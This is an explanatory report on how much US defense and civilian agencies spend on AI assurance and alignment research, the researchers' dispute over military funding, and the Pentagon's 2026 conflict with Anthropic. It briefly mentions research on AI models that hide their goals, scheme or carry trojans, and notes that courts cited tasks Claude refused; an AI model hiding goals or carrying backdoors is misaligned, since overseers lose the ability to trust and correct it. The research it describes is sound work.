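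Classified programs may include more spending on AI assurance, but the public budget books do not detail them. HigherGov's *DARPA Advanced Technology Development* describes a project that pays for such programs. DARPA requested $974 million for this project in fiscal 2026, according to Forecast International's *DARPA's Advanced Technology Development and Commercialization* (2026). The agency's whole research request that year was $4.57 billion, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federal budget authority for National defense (050) R&D and R&D plant*, so outsiders cannot see what about 21% of it is for.

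The broadest official count is the *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), in which the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body, collects federal agencies' computing research budgets. It lists IARPA as a participating agency but gives no budget for it, so it leaves out the cost of IARPA's TrojAI program.

Broad labels make assurance spending as hard to measure as secrecy does. Granted AI (2026), a site for grant applicants, puts the fiscal 2025 budget of AI Forward, DARPA's initiative on trustworthy AI, at $310 million. The National Science and Technology Council puts all of DARPA's AI research that year at $323.9 million. If both figures are right and count the same kind of work, the "trustworthy" label covers 96% of DARPA's spending on AI research and is too broad to show how much goes to assurance.

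### Assurance beside the rest of military AI

Estimates of total military AI spending depend mostly on whether they include drones. *Pentagon's $13.4B AI Budget Sets Defense Spending Record* (Almeida, 2026), a blog post for contractors, put the fiscal 2026 total for AI and autonomous systems at $13.4 billion, including $9.4 billion for aerial drones and $200 million for AI and automation technologies. The National Science and Technology Council's figures for the same year include $582 million for Pentagon AI research, almost three times Almeida's $200 million, so the two figures must cover different things.

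Even so, assurance is a small part of any such total. If all the AI research funding DARPA requested for fiscal 2026 were for assurance, it would equal 1.8% of the $13.4 billion. The $57 million estimated for three programs in the previous year would equal about 0.4%.

The gap would widen under the fiscal 2027 request. The Pentagon asked for over $74 billion for drones and defenses against them, according to the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request*. That is more than 300 times DARPA's AI research request for 2026, though it covers equipment purchases as well as research. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* reports that the Pentagon also wants $4.2 billion for its own AI computing infrastructure. All of that would have to come through reconciliation, a procedure that lets Congress pass some budget measures without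 the usual Senate supermajority. The Congressional Research Service counts $350 billion of the whole request as reconciliation money. Congress could refuse that money and still pass an ordinary defense budget.

The Pentagon's fiscal 2027 request would cut its account for independent operational testing from $336.1 million in 2026 to $112.4 million, according to the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026). The cut is 21 times the $10.6 million that DOT&E received in 2024 to oversee more fast-track programs. The account covers tests of ships and missiles as well as AI, and the share that went to AI assurance is unknown. But if the cut left fewer independent testers, fewer people could use a new trojan detector or a better test for generative AI.

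### What a single award buys

Contract sums are easier to check than program budgets. Kitware received $3.7 million to build its toolkit for AI Quantified and run the tests. SRI International's share of ANSR is $5.4 million, according to SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*. Four companies shared $20.9 million under CAML, an average of $5.2 million each. A typical DARPA team therefore seems to receive about $5 million over several years.

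AI Forge awards are smaller and shorter. In DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a notice to universities, the agency planned several projects a year, each lasting up to a year and costing from $750,000 to $3 million or more. If "several" means five, the program would spend $3.75 million to $15 million or more a year. Five projects at the first round's limit of $1.5 million each would cost $7.5 million.

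Suppose one researcher costs $250,000 a year, including equipment and overheads, which is an assumed but reasonable figure. An AI Forge project could then employ between three and 12 people for a year, and Kitware's contract could employ five people for three years. Teams of this size are normal for academic research but small for a project that has to train many models, although the companies in AI Forge also contribute credits for using their models.

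DARPA (2026) justifies AI Forge partly by saying that its research challenges lack "immediate commercial payoff", which leaves them "underfunded and under-explored". DARPA has a reason to say this because it is asking for money, and the claim can't be checked against budgets that don't list safety spending separately. At $7.5 million a year, AI Forge's projects would be about 3% of DARPA's AI research request for 2026, so they could fill only a small part of any real shortage.

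### The federal figures, side by side

The table covers fiscal 2025, for which the figures rest on money that Congress had approved, and the president's request for fiscal 2026.

| What the figure counts | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 request | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANSR only | $19.0 million | $4.0 million | Forecast International |
| DARPA research on AI of every kind | $323.9 million | $241.8 million | National Science and Technology Council |
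| Other Pentagon research on AI | $429.9 million | $340.3 million | National Science and Technology Council |
| NSF research on AI | $549.4 million | $412.0 million | National Science and Technology Council |
| NIST research on AI | $47.1 million | $47.8 million | National Science and Technology Council |
| All federal research on AI, including the four rows above | $2,357.4 million | $1,834.0 million | National Science and Technology Council |

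These rows leave out AI work that agencies report mainly under other headings, such as robotics or data management. In fiscal 2025, that work came to $340.7 million at NSF and $100.7 million at the Pentagon outside DARPA. The Pentagon's $429.9 million also includes a one-time supplement of $100 million. The 2026 request is probably lower than what agencies went on to spend, because they tend to spend more on computing research than they request.

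In both years, the Pentagon, including DARPA, accounts for about 32% of the federal total and spends about 1.3 times as much on AI research as NSF and NIST together. But only the ANSR row covers assurance alone, and no row covers alignment alone. An NSF grant to make a medical classifier more accurate would count as AI research, and so would one to study how a model hides its goals. NIST's row combines its center for testing advanced AI with the rest of its work.

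The table also omits most funders of alignment research. Charitable foundations fund it, Britain's AI Security Institute supports it with public money, and AI companies do their own, such as Anthropic's work on sleeper agents. Companies do not have to publish what they spend on safety, and any figure they did publish could include work that mostly addresses misuse by people rather than misaligned aims, such as stopping a chatbot from explaining how to make a bomb.

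### A low and a high estimate

The defense assurance work with a known price adds up to roughly $20 million a year. ANSR cost $19 million in fiscal 2025, and Kitware's AI Quantified contract adds about $1.2 million a year if spread over the program's planned three years. Actual spending is certainly higher, since this total leaves out AI Quantified's other teams, SABER and everything at IARPA.

A high estimate counts all $324 million of DARPA's AI research as assurance. Other parts of the Pentagon, and IARPA, may also fund some assurance, but the true total is probably well below $324 million because so much of DARPA's AI research has other purposes. The earlier guess of $57 million for three programs falls between the low and high estimates.

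On the civilian side, NSF and NIST together spent $596.5 million on AI research in 2025. Suppose the share that concerned safety or alignment was somewhere between 2% and 20%, or between $12 million and $119 million. Those percentages are assumptions, chosen to be far apart. The lowest ratio of defense to civilian spending is then

20 / 119 ≈ 0.17,

and the highest is

324 / 12 = 27.

Defense agencies might spend a sixth as much as NSF and NIST on making AI trustworthy, or 27 times as much, depending almost entirely on what counts as assurance and alignment.

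AI Forge makes the sorting even harder because DARPA and NSF lead it together. An AI Forge project on misaligned goals could be counted as defense spending because of its purpose, as civilian spending because NSF paid for part of it, or mistakenly as both. At $7.5 million a year, AI Forge would add little to the high estimate but more than a third to the low one.

Counting money from foundations, companies and foreign governments can only lower the ratio of defense to civilian funding. If together they spend $200 million a year, which is also an invented number, the range becomes 0.06 to 1.5. If they spend more than $312 million, civilian funding is larger even under the assumptions most favorable to defense, which put defense at $324 million and other civilian funding at $12 million. A few frontier AI companies could plausibly spend that much between them, counting salaries and computing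 time.

The public evidence therefore does not show that defense agencies are the main funders of research on whether AI can be trusted. That would be true only if the high estimate for defense were right and everyone outside the federal government spent fairly little. The evidence also does not show that defense spending is trivial. At $57 million, it would exceed NSF and NIST spending on AI safety if less than about 10% of their AI research concerned safety.

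The Pentagon spends far more on drones than even the high estimate for assurance. The president's fiscal 2026 request for AI research was about 25% below the 2025 level at both DARPA and NSF, so it gave no sign of money moving from one agency to the other.

Defense and civilian funding may also buy different things because they can draw on different researchers. DARPA expects to limit the lead researchers on AI Forge projects to US citizens and permanent residents, which would exclude many people who work on alignment at American universities. Foundations and AI companies can usually hire whomever they want.

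The uncertainty matters most for judging whether the same money would do more if civilian agencies spent it. If the government had given ANSR's $19 million to NSF for alignment grants in 2025, it would have more than doubled NSF and NIST's safety spending if they were spending $12 million, but added only 16% if they were spending $119 million. In the second case, the quality of the projects would probably have mattered more than the size of the transfer.

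## The dispute among AI safety researchers over defense and intelligence money

Some AI safety researchers would turn down a DARPA grant even if it did more for alignment than the same money from NSF. They object to helping armed forces, or they expect the sponsor to steer the research toward its own goals. Others think that if researchers refuse, the Pentagon will use AI just as widely, but the AI will be less trustworthy.

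The dispute covers two kinds of deal. Under a research grant, an agency pays for a method, such as a way to detect misaligned goals, and the researchers can usually publish it. Under a supply contract, a company lets the Pentagon use a finished model, often on classified networks. Most of the public fights of 2026 were about supply contracts, and only some of the arguments apply to both kinds of deal.

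### The case for taking the money

AE Studio, a software company with an alignment research team, has taken DARPA money and publicly argued for taking it. In early 2026 it invited alignment researchers to apply to AICRAFT, a DARPA-funded project that would lend each of six researchers a team of engineers for two weeks. The project was meant to test risky ideas that might otherwise go untested.

Mike Vaiana of AE Studio also posted the welcome to AI Forge on LessWrong that June. He has since advertised another government-funded round of two-week projects. Researchers brought their own questions to AICRAFT, but in the new round they must address one of six that AE Studio chose.

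Judd Rosenblatt (2025), the company's founder, argued in *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* that DARPA-style programs could pay for alignment ideas that mainstream funders ignore. He expects the vast majority of such ideas to fail. But if, for illustration, each of six projects had a 10% chance of producing something worth pursuing, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.9^6, or about 47%. Two-week projects are too short to establish much about scheming, so they are mainly useful for weeding out ideas cheaply.

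Rosenblatt also argues that alignment work need not slow developers down. He lists ten studies in which methods from alignment research improved a model's performance, including one that trained a small model to correct a larger one's answers. Judging by his descriptions, the studies measured things like helpfulness and accuracy in mathematics, and none tested whether a model hides its goals, so they are weak evidence that research on scheming would improve performance. They could also worry an opponent of military AI, because the same methods would make the Pentagon's models more capable.

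A further argument is that armed forces need alignment more than most customers do, since they cannot rely on a system that pursues hidden aims. AE Studio calls alignment "a national asset" and takes its case to officials in Congress, the White House and the defense agencies. The need is real, but the Pentagon's testing guidance does not yet include a method for finding hidden behavior. The argument would be much stronger if a detector developed with a defense or intelligence grant became part of a test that a military system had to pass.

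Supporters also point out that the results can be public. DARPA (2026) describes AI Forge as "fundamental" research, and the Pentagon's budget classed AICRAFT as basic research, so teams in both can normally publish. The contract, rather than these labels, determines who owns the code and whether an agency can delay a paper, and researchers can read it before signing.

Accepting defense money does not rule out other sponsors. The AI Alignment Foundation, a nonprofit founded by AE Studio, lists the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic among its funders and says it engages "actively with DARPA". That could mean advising DARPA, bidding for its money or receiving some.

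### What the objectors fear

AICRAFT's opponents argued that armed forces are the most dangerous users an AI system could have, because they want some of their systems to be dangerous. On this view, aligning a model with a military's wishes makes the model a better weapon.

A milder version of the objection is that better assurance can lead to more mistakes, because commanders use a tool more when they trust it. Suppose a targeting aid misidentifies 5% of the people it examines, and commanders trust it so little that they use it only 100 times a month. It makes about five mistakes a month. If researchers cut the error rate to 1% and commanders use it 1,000 times, it makes about ten. But if commanders would have used the flawed version 1,000 times anyway, the research cuts the mistakes from about 50 to ten. In general, mistakes rise if use grows by a larger factor than the error rate falls.

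So the objection depends partly on whether weak assurance holds the Pentagon back. It does not seem to for chatbots and software that supports staff. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, has said that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*, and the department made generative AI available to a million users soon after cutting its independent testers. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran Project Maven, an early Pentagon AI program, has questioned whether fast deployment is compromising rigorous tests. Autonomous weapons are a harder case for the supporters. The Pentagon's 2023 policy required rigorous testing before anyone fielded one, so a better way to pass tests could remove an obstacle to fielding them.

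Objectors also fear that the sponsor will decide which problems count. DARPA openly seeks this influence, writing that its focus on security and reliability "helps steer the broader AI community" toward capabilities that national security needs. Erwin Gianchandani of NSF expects AI Forge to "propel advancements in AI capabilities", which would worry researchers who think capabilities are advancing too fast.

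Outsiders could check how much the money steers research by comparing what teams proposed to other funders with what they did under AI Forge, but the program has not yet named its winners. In AICRAFT, AE Studio picked the six researchers, and the best projects then went to DARPA as candidates for a three-month extension. A proposal on supervising future AI researchers might therefore have got its two weeks and then lost the extension to one on keeping today's agents reliable.

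People who distrust the AI safety movement itself make a different criticism. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) accuses AI technologists of "safety revisionism", meaning that they replace established safety methods with vague ones and so help the military adopt AI sooner. It calls for large general-purpose models in defense to meet the same standards as other safety-critical systems. The AI Now Institute adds that talk of an arms race and "existential risk" serves to justify a faster rollout.

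These critics want stricter assurance, so they object more to weak tests than to who pays for them. They want to know, in the AI Now Institute's words, "whether, and under what conditions" military AI could ever be safe. Research can answer that only if "never" is an acceptable result. No sponsor of the programs described so far has announced abandoning a military AI system because of the evidence, though such a decision could easily be secret.

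The last fear is that visible military ties will make rival countries race harder. Rivals have far more reason to react to the Pentagon's drone budget than to a few million dollars of university grants, and anyone in China can read about a published trojan detection method. The way researchers describe their work may do more harm than the money, because officials who are told that alignment is a national advantage may become less willing to share it. Nobody has measured how much any of this adds to military competition, and it would be very hard to separate from the other causes.

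### From Project Maven to Google's classified contract

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

The protest ended Google's part in Maven, but the program continued. The software that grew out of it is now Palantir's Maven Smart System, which NATO uses and which can help identify military targets. Poland signed a five-year deal for it, worth about $300 million, on 27 November 2026, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*. This supports the view that refusing does not stop the military from building AI. But the protest did lead Google to adopt a written limit on weapons work, which it kept for almost seven years before removing it in February 2025.

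Like Google, OpenAI changed its policy. In early 2024 it removed "military and warfare" from its list of prohibited uses. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute called the remaining language vague and questioned how OpenAI would enforce it.

In 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models in classified settings for any lawful purpose. Citing the BBC, Dennis (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineers Quit Over Military AI* that the agreement excludes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, including target selection, unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control". The value of that exception depends on what counts as appropriate. Sarah Shoker, former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the BBC that people can hardly check hundreds of AI-selected targets in a short time. For example, an officer with five hours to check 300 targets would have one minute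 for each.

Several people left Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, in protest. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher, said Google seemed to have "no right to control or veto" what the Pentagon did with Google's models and limited ability to see how the Pentagon used them. Sofia Liguori, an engineer, objected to the work with the US and Israeli militaries and said colleagues feared retaliation for speaking up. Google replied that it has dedicated channels for concerns and forbids retaliation. IBTimes UK notes that the reporting does not establish that Google's models select targets by themselves.

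In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, alignment researcher Alex Turner describes his long attempt to stop the deal from inside the company. He appealed to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and proposed a framework that he says nobody evaluated. He concludes that powerful people and institutions "failed to keep their AI ethics promises under pressure".

His experience counts against the hope that safety researchers gain influence by being close to important decisions, although it is one person's account and he was opposing a contract his employer wanted. A university team with an AI Forge grant would have no say over such contracts either, but it would have a more modest influence by presenting its results to a council that includes agencies that might use them.

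Kirsch's complaint is strong, but it applies only to supply contracts. Once a model runs on a classified network, its maker may be unable to tell whether the customer is respecting the agreed limits. A trojan detector published by a university is different, because anyone may use it for any purpose and no one has agreed to limits.

### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon's answer

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using them for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which cites CNBC. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct companies' output, to make Anthropic supply a version of Claude tailored to the military's needs, according to the Future of Life Institute's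 *DoW vs. Anthropic*.

Employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter asking their leaders to refuse the same demands, which they described as permission for "autonomously killing people without human oversight" and for domestic mass surveillance (quoted in Lee, 2026). OpenAI nevertheless reached its own deal with the Pentagon that week. OpenAI (2026) states that the agreement prohibits mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions, and that OpenAI staff will help oversee the work.

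Those limits look much like Anthropic's, so outsiders can't easily tell why the Pentagon accepted them but punished Anthropic. Most accounts of the dispute mention only Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance, but in November Michael said its terms also ban battlefield management and weapons development. Anyone with both companies' full terms could settle the question.

In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The designations let the government bar military contractors from using Claude in their defense work. Anthropic challenged both in court and won one case.

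On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She held that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude but could not punish the company for refusing its terms (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic meant well, but held that the law concerns "what Anthropic does, not why" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

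The appeals court's reasoning is relevant to trojan research because trojans are also a supply-chain risk. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. The judges thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates, and they cited tasks that Claude had refused, though Anthropic had since resolved those problems (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026)). A trojan is dangerous because its maker conceals it, whereas Anthropic had announced its restrictions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson similarly argued in dissent that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

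Better assurance could have narrowed this part of the dispute. If the Pentagon could test every update for new refusals before installing it, a fear of future manipulation would be easier to confirm or dismiss. It would not have settled the disagreement over autonomous weapons, because both sides understood that restriction.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are few to predict from. As of early December, the court does not appear to have decided. Until it does, the ban on Claude in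 defense work stands, though the ruling does not bar the rest of the federal government from using it. Anthropic estimates its lost business in the billions of dollars, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

For safety researchers, the episode is evidence about how much influence a supplier has. Anthropic lost its military contracts, and the Pentagon has cleared at least six other firms for its classified networks, so it can replace a supplier that sets limits. The military also reportedly used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. None of this involved a research grant, but a university team that taught a model to refuse unlawful orders might now wonder whether a military buyer would treat the refusals as a defect.

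### Disagreements that facts cannot settle

Much of the dispute over grants is about facts a researcher can look up, such as whether a contract allows publication, whether the work is classified and whether a sponsor changed the question after the award. Researchers who agree on these facts could still disagree about taking the money because they view the US armed forces differently. Those who consider the armed forces broadly legitimate will see the mistakes that better assurance prevents as a benefit, while those who oppose US wars will also consider the harm done by strikes that go as planned.

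After Anthropic's refusal, Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, argued that safety and basic rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and called on lawmakers to write the limits into law (Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* (2026)). The changes at Google and OpenAI support his argument, and Anthropic dropped a central safety pledge the same week. A law could bind every supplier and stay in force when a company's management changes, but it would not help a researcher who objects to legal military work.

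Researchers can also set their own limits. In 2018 the Future of Life Institute organized a pledge whose signatories promised not to take part in developing lethal autonomous weapons. The pledge doesn't restrict who funds their work, so a signatory could still take IARPA money to look for trojans.

A safety organization could go further and accept defense money only for unclassified work that it is free to publish and that is not for a particular weapon. AI Forge would probably qualify, but Google's classified contract would not. The rule would not satisfy AICRAFT's strongest critics, because the Pentagon can use a published method in any weapon.
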